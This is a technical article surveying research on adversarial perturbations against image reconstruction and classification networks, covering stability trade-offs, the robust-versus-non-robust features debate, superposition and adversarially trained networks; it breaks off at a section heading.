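
A scanner that measures only the sum of two pixels gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no method can recover both images. If the second image is (0, 1.01) instead, its measurement is 1.01, and a method can recover both images from exact measurements. But the images are 1.42 apart while their measurements are only 0.01 apart, a stretch factor of 142. For such a method, a 1% error in the measurement is enough to move the bright spot from one pixel to the other.

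A more stable method could set each pixel to half the sum. Its stretch factor is only 0.71 because it doesn't distinguish between the two images, but its output is about 0.71 away from either one.

Prior knowledge can remove the conflict. If the second pixel is always dark in the images of interest, a method can return the sum for the first pixel and zero for the second, which is exact and has a stretch factor of 1. But if the assumption is wrong and the true image is (0, 1), the method returns (1, 0), which looks sharp and plausible but shows the bright spot in the wrong place. Classical methods make a similar assumption when they look for images with few edges.

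The *kernel* of A is the set of changes that leave every measurement the same. In this example, these changes add to one pixel exactly what they take from the other. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and Adcock, 2020) uses the kernel to explain instability in trained networks. It shows that a network may outperform the best classical methods by giving up stability, and that random noise can then be enough to cause errors.

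This fits a pattern among the six networks, in which those that were very stable in one test tended to be very unstable in another. Deep MRI recovered letters that had never appeared in its training images, but tiny perturbations severely distorted its output. Sensitivity to fine detail and sensitivity to perturbations may therefore have the same source, though six networks are too few to establish this.

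A plausible feature that the network has invented is usually called a *hallucination*. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 review, notes that the risk of hallucinations increases as scanners take fewer measurements, and concludes that no method can combine perfect accuracy, perfect stability and no hallucinations. It nevertheless recommends similar caution for learned and conventional ways of speeding up scans.

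### Attacking the classical method too

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) trained more than 25 networks and compared them with a classical method, *total-variation minimisation*. Among the images that fit the measurements, this method selects the one with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. For suitable images and scanners, its error provably grows at most in proportion to the noise. They designed separate perturbations for the networks and for the classical method.

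The attack fixes the length of the measurement error e and maximises the error in the reconstruction:

max ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖ such that ‖e‖ ≤ η.

Attacking total variation is awkward because the method is itself an optimisation with many steps. Genzel and colleagues wrote out a shortened version of those steps as one long calculation and computed its gradient. If the shortening weakened the attack, total variation would appear more robust than it is, so the shortening is unlikely to bias the comparison in the networks' favour.

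They used simple one-dimensional signals, MNIST digits, synthetic images of ellipses and real MRI scans of knees. In every case they found networks at least as robust as total variation. For the ellipses, the networks' errors were almost invisible until the perturbation reached about 3% of the length of the MRI measurements, or 1% for CT. On the knee scans, total variation blurred fine details, and blurred them more as the perturbations grew. The networks kept the images sharp and the centre of the knee largely correct.

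Neural networks and classical methods were both much more sensitive to designed perturbations than to random noise of the same size, so this gap is not unique to neural networks. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, describes similar results by Darestani and colleagues, who found that classical methods are also unstable and that networks can be more robust.

Genzel and colleagues suspect that the networks in the earlier study were unstable partly because their training did not account for noise. In one of their experiments, a digit network trained on exact measurements failed badly once the perturbation reached about 15% of the measurements' length, while the same design trained on noisy measurements did not. But a lack of noise in training can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP as trained on noisy data, and it was also unstable.

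The two-pixel example shows why noise helps. Suppose a network receives measurements of (1, 0) and (0, 1.01) equally often, and each measured sum has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise is five times the difference between the two sums, so the network can rarely identify the image. The output with the smallest average squared error is a mixture of the two images, weighted by their probabilities given the measured sum. This rule's stretch factor is at most about 1.42, a hundredth of what exact recovery requires, but its output is typically about 0.7 from the true image.

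The networks of Genzel and colleagues therefore don't contradict the argument about the kernel, because a network can be robust if it doesn't try to separate images that the measurements barely distinguish. The theoretical work in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) is consistent with this. It finds very robust networks when the noise is large, but describes strong evidence that networks can't be both stable and highly accurate when the noise is small. Genzel and colleagues also don't claim that every network is stable.

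### Stable networks outside the chosen design

A stable and accurate network can exist even when training doesn't find it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove this for certain problems with two classes, so their theorem concerns labels rather than reconstructions. Suppose someone fixes the number of layers and units, then draws enough training and test points. For the problems in the theorem, the following statements hold together with high probability:

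- Some network of the chosen size labels every training and test point correctly.
- For every network of that size, including the accurate ones, a single perturbation of at most two input values gives wrong outputs on many of these points. The perturbation can be shorter than any limit set in advance.
- A network of a different size labels all the points correctly and keeps those labels within a small distance of each.

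For example, suppose the true label switches back and forth 1,000 times as x_1 increases, and x_2 is 0 for one class and 0.0001 for the other. A network with one layer of ten ReLUs can switch its label at most 11 times along x_1, so it can't match all 1,000 switches. It can still label every example correctly by using x_2, but then a change of 0.0001 in x_2 flips the label. A larger network could match the switches along x_1 and ignore x_2.

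The obstacle here is the size of the network. In the earlier result on gradient training, a robust network of the same design existed, but training did not find it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method, including adversarial training, can solve the problem while the size stays fixed. They also prove that some networks are near-optimal solutions to standard training problems, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute them with probability above one half.

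The first theorem covers specially constructed problems, and other problems can behave differently. For example, the exact proofs for MNIST cover a fixed-size network that is robust on most test digits. The theorem's distances are also far smaller than the perturbations that researchers measure on photographs. Multiplying the number of examples by ten divides the guaranteed safe distance by 10,000, and with 50,000 examples that distance would be below 10⁻¹⁸ if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1.

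*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) gives FIRENET as an example of a reconstruction network that is both accurate and stable. Its guarantee requires the images to have a particular kind of sparse structure, and its construction accounts for the kernel. As in the two-pixel example, a network can be both accurate and stable if the images of interest have sufficiently different measurements.

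### Meaningful errors from meaningless changes

A perturbation can look like noise and still produce an output error that looks meaningful. In the autoencoder attacks this is partly by design, since the attacker chooses the output. The Deep MRI errors are stronger evidence, because nobody chose a target, yet some of the false features looked as if they belonged in the scan. With AUTOMAP, however, both the perturbations and the errors looked like white noise, and the errors gradually hid a heart symbol that the researchers had drawn in the brain image.

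False features often resemble features of the training images. In experiments by Genzel and colleagues, strong perturbations caused networks trained on ellipses to reconstruct false ellipses, and produced tiny false blood vessels in the fatty tissue of knee scans. *The troublesome kernel* reports that the evaluation of the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition in MRI reconstruction, called hallucinated features unacceptable, and especially problematic when they resemble normal anatomy.

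The perturbation had added faint but real evidence of ellipses to the measurements, so the networks had not invented them. When Genzel and colleagues reconstructed the same perturbed MRI measurements with total variation, which uses no training images, the same ellipses appeared. In the CT case, the ellipses were already visible after the standard conversion of measurements into an image, before the network had processed it. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging*, a recent review, reserves the term "hallucination" for artefacts that come from the learned part of the system and not from the data, so the term doesn't cover these ellipses.

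Some altered inputs to autoencoders also contained visible traces of the target. Kos and colleagues show twelve SVHN pictures that they altered so that the autoencoder would reconstruct them as a particular 0, which worked for eleven. Two of the twelve altered inputs looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether one looked at the light or dark areas. Changing a whole reconstruction took a larger perturbation than changing a label, and in these cases the perturbation began to resemble its target.

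## Training on relabelled images: whether perturbations carry class information

A perturbation that looks like noise may still carry information about the class it produces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with the learner test, in which a new network trains on perturbed images with their new labels. They concluded that small perturbations can fool networks largely because the networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice.

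### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

- *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the class;
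- *robust* if the average of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is also above zero, so that it still tends to match after an attacker has done the worst possible to every picture;
- *useful but non-robust* if it clearly predicts the class before the attack but points to the wrong class after it.

For example, suppose each input has two coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. An attacker who can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.2 can lower these figures to 0.57 and −0.89. The second coordinate therefore predicts the class better than the first on ordinary inputs, but under attack it usually indicates the wrong class.

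Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage use of the second feature. That feature alone gives the right class 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x_1 + 40x_2 and is right 98.7% of the time. Its boundary lies about 0.12 from the average member of each class, and the shortest perturbation that crosses it changes almost nothing except x_2. That perturbation adds real evidence of the other class, even though x_2 varies very little.

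### A dog stored as "cat"

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then give each training picture a random new label and alter the picture to match it. If a picture of a dog is given the label "cat", for example, they use 100 small steps of projected gradient descent to lower the network's loss for "cat", keeping the perturbation within an ℓ2 length of 0.5. This is less than a third of the length of a change of 8/255 in every value, so the picture still looks like the same dog. They store the altered picture under the label "cat".

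About nine in ten labels in the new collection look wrong to a person, and the rest are right by chance. A second network, with new random starting weights, trains only on this collection. It then labels 63.3% of unperturbed test photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10% right, and a network trained on the original pictures gets 95.3%.

The researchers also tested the network on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs, in case methods had become tuned to the usual test set through years of reuse. The network classified 55% of the newer photographs correctly, so it had learned something about real cats from pictures of dogs, ships and frogs with "cat" perturbations.

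### Why systematic relabelling is the harder test

A sceptic could object that the network learned from faint changes to visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker can change it by only 0.1. After random relabelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature the attack has raised to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature it has raised to −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. The robust feature therefore slightly predicts the new label, in the correct direction.

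Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could matter. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on the randomly relabelled pictures using those features alone, and reached 23.5% on ordinary photographs. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because more complex robust features might reveal more. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but the CIFAR-10 total that Ilyas and colleagues published is 63.3%.)

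Systematic relabelling closes this loophole by giving every class the label of the next one in the list, so all deer are labelled "dog", all dogs are labelled "frog", and so on. In the two-class example, every cat is labelled "dog" with a feature value of 0.9, and every dog is labelled "cat" with a value of −0.9. The attack is too weak to reverse the feature, so a network that relies on it learns the classes backwards. Goh's robust features gave only 6.81% accuracy after this relabelling, which is worse than guessing.

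The full network nevertheless got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right. During training it could have used either the visible animal or the perturbation, since both predicted the label. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the visible dog predicts "frog", but the faint patterns that come with real dogs predict "dog". The network gave the shifted answer, such as "frog" for a dog, for only 16.2% of the test photographs, so it followed the faint patterns more often than the visible animal.

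As a check, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size seldom change that network's label, so they should contain little evidence of the new class. The network trained on these images learned mostly from their visible content, giving the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%.

On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% after random relabelling and 64.4% after systematic relabelling. These figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If each class has the same number of test pictures, always answering "dog" would score 58%. The CIFAR-10 result is better supported. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran,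 both initially sceptical, each reimplemented the experiment and got it to work.

### Pictures without the fragile features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training pictures should make ordinary training produce more robust networks. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training picture x, they chose another training picture at random, altered it until its activations in the robust network's last hidden layer almost matched those of x, and gave the result x's label.

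The altered picture comes to look like x because the robust network responds mainly to visible features. Features it doesn't respond to are left over from the randomly chosen picture, so they don't help predict the label. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, and the results still looked like the randomly chosen pictures.

The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and under attacks of two ℓ2 sizes.

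| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone gave ordinary training a good deal of robustness, so fragility can't come entirely from the training method. But filtering the data is a poor substitute for adversarial training. The new network had well under half the adversarially trained network's robustness at the larger perturbation size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacked a network trained on such filtered pictures with AutoAttack under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and only 12.37% of its labels stayed correct. Without the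 usual random flips and crops in training, 4.27% stayed correct.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to two bell-shaped classes like those in the example above. A standard classifier gives each coordinate a weight equal to its class average divided by its variance. For small attacks, robust training replaces each variance s with approximately

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

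where λ falls as the attacker gets stronger. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances 1 and 0.0025 become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weight on the second coordinate drops from 40 times the first to about the same. The average member of each class is then 0.77 from the boundary instead of 0.12, while accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%. The shortest perturbation also points more nearly from one class average to the other, which is one reason to expect perturbations of robust networks to look more meaningful.

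### Shared features, shared perturbations

This account could explain transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. Two networks trained on separate samples of photographs can learn the same faint but predictive patterns, and a perturbation that changes those patterns will then affect both.

To test whether different networks learn shared features, Ilyas and colleagues used one network to make systematically relabelled images and trained five different network designs on them. The designs that classified ordinary photographs more accurately after this training were also fooled more often by the first network's perturbations. Five designs is a small sample, but shared features would produce this pattern.

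### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can change a network's label without containing anything useful to other learners. He trained a target network f and ten others, f_1 to f_10, that differed only in their random start. His attack then minimised

L(f, x + δ, new label) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, true label).

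The first term pushes f towards predicting the new label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true one. Any pattern that shifts all the networks towards the new class raises the second term, so the attack has to exploit peculiarities of f.

Both this attack and the standard one fooled f more than 98% of the time. The table shows how often their perturbations also made a freshly trained network give the new label. The last two columns are for a network trained on the systematically relabelled pictures.

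| Perturbations | New label on another network | Correct label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned only to label dogs as "frog". The second term of his formula can also strengthen the evidence for the true class, which may have made this mislabelling easier to learn. His ℓ2 limit was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't show that perturbations without class information exist at the smaller size.

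Even with the standard perturbations, the network in the ℓ∞ case gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, which means it relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. How much a learner relies on the perturbations clearly depends on the set-up.

Nakkiran also built a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel and one label in ten wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

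The original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial perturbations come from useful features, so repairing overfitting and similar faults won't be enough. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the link between transfer and learning, since they don't fool other networks and other networks learn nothing from them. Both points are fair, but they leave open how much of a typical minimal perturbation is useful information. A gradient contains whatever changes the label most quickly, which can include both useful patterns and quirks of the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that directly use features of the data from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

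### Learning from a network's mistakes

The new labels in the main experiment come from attacks on a trained network, so they might transfer what that network learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, tested this without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it mislabelled, with their incorrect labels. A new network trained only on these pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

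In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on the clothing with these labels recognised 91.04% of real MNIST digits. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that distilling features is exactly what they had proposed. If a network calls a horse on grass "frog" because frog pictures are often green, a second network can learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. The link helps with real frogs only because it holds in the data. They also pointed to Nakkiran's perturbed images, whose labels match the first network's predictions just as well but teach a second network nothing about the true classes. So matching a trained network's predictions isn't enough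 for the labels to teach the true classes. Wallace's results do show that a network can learn useful features from many kinds of mistakes, including but not limited to those caused by perturbations.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises a further objection, to the definitions. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust because it predicts the class and fails under attack, yet its fragile part contains no information. The tilted classifier x_1 + 100x_2, in which x_2 has nothing to do with the class, is such a mixture. Attacking it changes mainly x_2, so a new network would learn nothing true from the result. The success of systematic relabelling therefore rules out these mixtures as the whole explanation.

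Goh also looked for real examples of useful but fragile features among linear features that separate trucks from frogs. Individual fine-grained patterns were fragile and nearly useless, but a weighted sum of many of them was useful and still fragile. This suggests why perturbations look like speckle, since the evidence for a class may consist of thousands of faint details, none recognisable on its own.

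According to the discussion overview, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks regard non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, that networks rely on superficial correlations. They cite networks that learned to classify photographs from fine detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. This detail was in the original photographs rather than added by an attacker.

### Learners that don't use labels

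Li and colleagues objected that a pattern may help a network trained on labels without being informative in general. They built robust and non-robust versions of two picture collections with the filtering method described above, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn from pictures alone:

- *Contrastive learning* gives similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture.
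- *Masked image modelling* fills in hidden patches.
- *Diffusion* learns to remove added noise.

A simple linear classifier, trained on the same collection, then had to read the class from each network's internal code. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached when both stages used the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The contrast was stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

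| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and not truly useful. But a network trained with labels extracted the information, so it must have been in the pictures. Training without labels puts little pressure on a network to record a faint pattern when it can use the visible content, which in the non-robust collection is unrelated to the label. The result is therefore better evidence that only some training methods can use these features than that the features don't exist.

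Li and colleagues' results do narrow the explanation of transfer. They found that perturbations transferred easily between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The divide between methods isn't absolute. Attacking a contrastive loss left a classifier 70.31% accurate, and attacking a simplified version of that loss left it 33.20% accurate, though attacking the classification loss directly left it only 0.78% accurate.

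### One pattern for most pictures

A perturbation that carries features of its own needn't depend much on the picture it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found almost invisible patterns that each make a network mislabel most natural photographs. Linear classifiers automatically have such a pattern, but finding one for deep networks was more surprising because their gradients change from picture to picture. The researchers infer that the boundaries near different photographs have related orientations. The patterns also worked well on other networks.

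Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these patterns can be regarded as non-robust features, which would be further evidence that such features are common. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* by treating the image and the perturbation as separate inputs. They described each input by the network's logits (raw class scores) and measured influence by correlation.

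Suppose a network's scores for dog, cat and ship are (8, 1, 0) for a picture alone, (1, 9, 2) for a perturbation alone and (2, 10, 1) for their sum. The sum's scores correlate at 0.98 with the perturbation's and at −0.30 with the picture's. The perturbation has practically decided the network's output, though a person looking at the sum sees only a dog.

Zhang and colleagues found that universal perturbations behave as the dominant features, while the pictures act like noise added to them. They used this to make universal perturbations for a chosen label from unrelated pictures, without the network's original training data. But dominating a network's scores is weaker evidence of class information than passing the learner test, because a quirk of the network could also dominate them.

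### Features that share space

A small change could also switch on the wrong feature because of *superposition*. Here a feature is a direction in the list of values that a layer produces, and it represents some property of the picture. A layer with n values has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how a network could store many more features if each is absent from most pictures. The directions then have to overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. The network can suppress this interference by ignoring activations below a threshold.

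For example, suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 300 unrelated features and turns on above a threshold of 0.3. If two of the unrelated features are fully active, they contribute 0.2 and the "cat" feature stays off. But if an attacker raises all 300 by about 0.0115, they contribute 300 × 0.1 × 0.0115, or about 0.35, and the "cat" feature turns on. If the features are separate in the input, this perturbation has a length of about 0.2 and contains none of the "cat" feature itself. Without overlap, the attacker would have to add more than 0.3 of the "cat" feature itself.

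The threshold works for ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but it fails when an attacker deliberately chooses an unusual combination. The 2025 paper adds that the weakness compounds from layer to layer, and bases its argument on earlier toy models in which attacks exploited this interference.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the mechanism in toy models and in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The experiments varied how often features occur and how strongly they are correlated. These properties determined how the features overlapped, which made particular attacks predictable. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but does not conclude that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and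 in a network with plenty of capacity that may be something other than superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability to perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of how many features a network stores per dimension. That estimate fell under adversarial training. But the review notes that some of the evidence from trained networks is indirect. One analysis compared attacks with interference in the final classification layer, but did not recover the features in earlier layers.

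The relabelling experiment is difficult to explain by interference alone. If a "cat" perturbation consists of tiny amounts of 300 unrelated features, a new network trained on it should learn that this combination means "cat", which wouldn't help it recognise real cats. Interference could still explain the result if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so that the combination also acts as a weak "cat" signal in the new network. This is plausible because the data influences how features overlap, but testing it would require a relabelling experiment on networks with known features.

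## Robustly trained networks: larger perturbations that begin to resemble objects

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If ordinary networks are fragile partly because they use such patterns, then changing an adversarially trained network's label should take a larger perturbation, and that perturbation should contain something a person can see. Measurements clearly support the prediction about size. The evidence on appearance is more mixed, because a perturbation can show a recognisable object even if the network and people classify pictures quite differently.

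### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table compares the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the usual starting point, with later networks. The data in the first three rows come from a late-2020 copy of RobustBench. WideResNet and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional designs, and Swin-L is a transformer.

| Network | Collection and ℓ∞ limit | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
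| Network of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The 2024 network without MeanSparse is the one trained by Bartoldson and colleagues. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether it still leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks it first, while *VanillaBench* gives the top place to the MeanSparse version, possibly because they used copies of the leaderboard from different dates. In either case progress has slowed. The best score rose by about 22 points between the network of Mądry and colleagues and late 2020, and by fewer than 10 after that. (The accuracies that anyone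 has proved at this limit are far lower.)

The ImageNet figures come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which checked them on 1,000 photographs. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* reports a mean accuracy of 46.69% under attack for the 30 robust ImageNet networks on its leaderboard, so these two networks are well above average.

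*VanillaBench* also compares each robust network's accuracy on unaltered images with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' accuracy is lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### How far more training could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, which they produced with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

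L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. (B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.) As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. For perfectly realistic pictures, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

The fit suggested that the previous leader, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. This forecast is much less certain, because it extrapolates far beyond any training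 run.

Their small study with human raters suggests one reason for a limit below 100%. In it, 727 attacked pictures were judged no longer recognisable as their original class. For 39% of these (about 280), most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. A change of at most 8/255 per value had made these pictures look like a different animal or vehicle. The other 61% became hard to identify. Leaving out all 727 pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

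The raters' reported averages imply that they correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong, and mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals. The photographs are tiny and were difficult for a strong network, so the attack can't be responsible for every human error.

The raters' estimated accuracy on the whole attacked test set, 90.46%, is close to the predicted ceiling for networks. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the ceiling applies to attacks on hypothetical, much better networks, whereas the raters saw perturbations made against one existing network. Nobody designed the perturbations to fool the raters, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robust accuracy.

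GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the same 2,629 pictures correctly, fewer than the human raters. The attack didn't target GPT-4 either, so the score reflects how well it classifies small, altered photographs. An attack that used GPT-4's own gradients might well lower the score further.

### Why visible patterns become the cheapest way to change a label

A linear classifier for two digits shows how penalizing sensitivity can make perturbations visible. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels lie on strokes that differ between the digits. Each of these pixels averages 0.3 above a midpoint for one digit and 0.3 below it for the other. The other 684 pixels average only 0.02 above or below their midpoints, but they also vary less, so ordinary training gives all 784 pixels the same weight.

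With a weight of 1 per pixel, an average digit has a score of 100 × 0.3 + 684 × 0.02, or about 43.7. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can lower the score by 784ε, so the label changes when ε reaches about 0.056. Most of that perturbation falls on pixels that have little to do with the strokes, and it looks like a faint speckle.

If the classifier is trained against attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.1, an attack can lower the score by 0.1 for each unit of weight. A faint pixel adds only 0.02 per unit of weight, so the classifier does better under attack without it. A stroke pixel adds 0.3, more than the attack can remove, so the classifier does better with it. With only the stroke pixels left, the average score is 30, and the attacker needs an ε of 0.3 to cancel it.

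The smallest perturbation that changes the label is now more than five times as large, and it affects only the strokes. It moves each stroke halfway towards the other digit, and doubling it turns the average of one class into the average of the other. The classifier also no longer uses whatever evidence the faint pixels held, so it will usually be less accurate on unaltered digits.

The same trade-off applies approximately to deep networks, although they are not linear. Adversarial training favours small gradients around images of dogs and cats, but the network's scores must still differ between the two classes. Both conditions can hold if the scores change gradually along directions in which dogs and cats differ greatly.

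The penalty favors strong patterns, whether or not they are meaningful. The network could still rely on the green background behind most pictures of frogs as easily as on the shape of a frog, or on a strong pattern that people would never use. The penalty also applies only near training pictures, so it doesn't directly limit how the network labels unusual pictures or static.

### Gradients that follow edges

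The gradients of adversarially trained networks do look different. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) displays the loss gradient as a picture, with one value for each input value, and for these networks it follows visible features such as the edges of objects. The paper takes this as a sign that their robustness is unlikely to come from gradients that are unsuitable for attacks, the way defensively distilled networks' robustness largely did.

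*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) used these gradients to make pictures. The method takes a classifier adversarially trained only to assign labels and repeatedly adjusts an input to raise the score of a chosen class. With one classifier per image collection, it generated new pictures, filled in missing parts, changed pictures from one kind to another, increased resolution and let users edit pictures interactively.

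Another use of robust classifiers, guiding diffusion models, allows a more direct comparison with ordinary networks. As a diffusion model turns noise into a picture, a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared a robust and an ordinary classifier in this role, starting from the same random numbers. The robust classifier led to better pictures, so its gradients held more information useful to the generator.

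Image synthesis is weaker evidence about minimal perturbations, because it keeps altering the image long after the label has changed. A search that stops as soon as the label changes may have added only the first traces of an object. The roughly 280 deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures are more relevant, because their perturbations stayed within 8/255 and still produced objects that people recognised.

*MAGIC* (2022), which uses a mildly robust classifier to generate pictures, describes two competing explanations for the visible structure. One is that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features. The other, conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, is that adversarial training confines gradients to directions close to the data manifold.

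*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) supports a version of the manifold explanation, in which a network that ignores changes leading away from natural pictures has a gradient made up mostly of changes that keep a picture plausible. The paper compared networks' gradients with a separate estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. Excessively robust networks for small ImageNet pictures were less accurate, and their gradients resembled the estimate less.

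The digit example suggests why too much robustness hurts. If training allows for changes above 0.3 per pixel, an attack on even the stroke pixels can take more from the score than those pixels add. The classifier then does best by giving every picture the same score, so its gradient is zero.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

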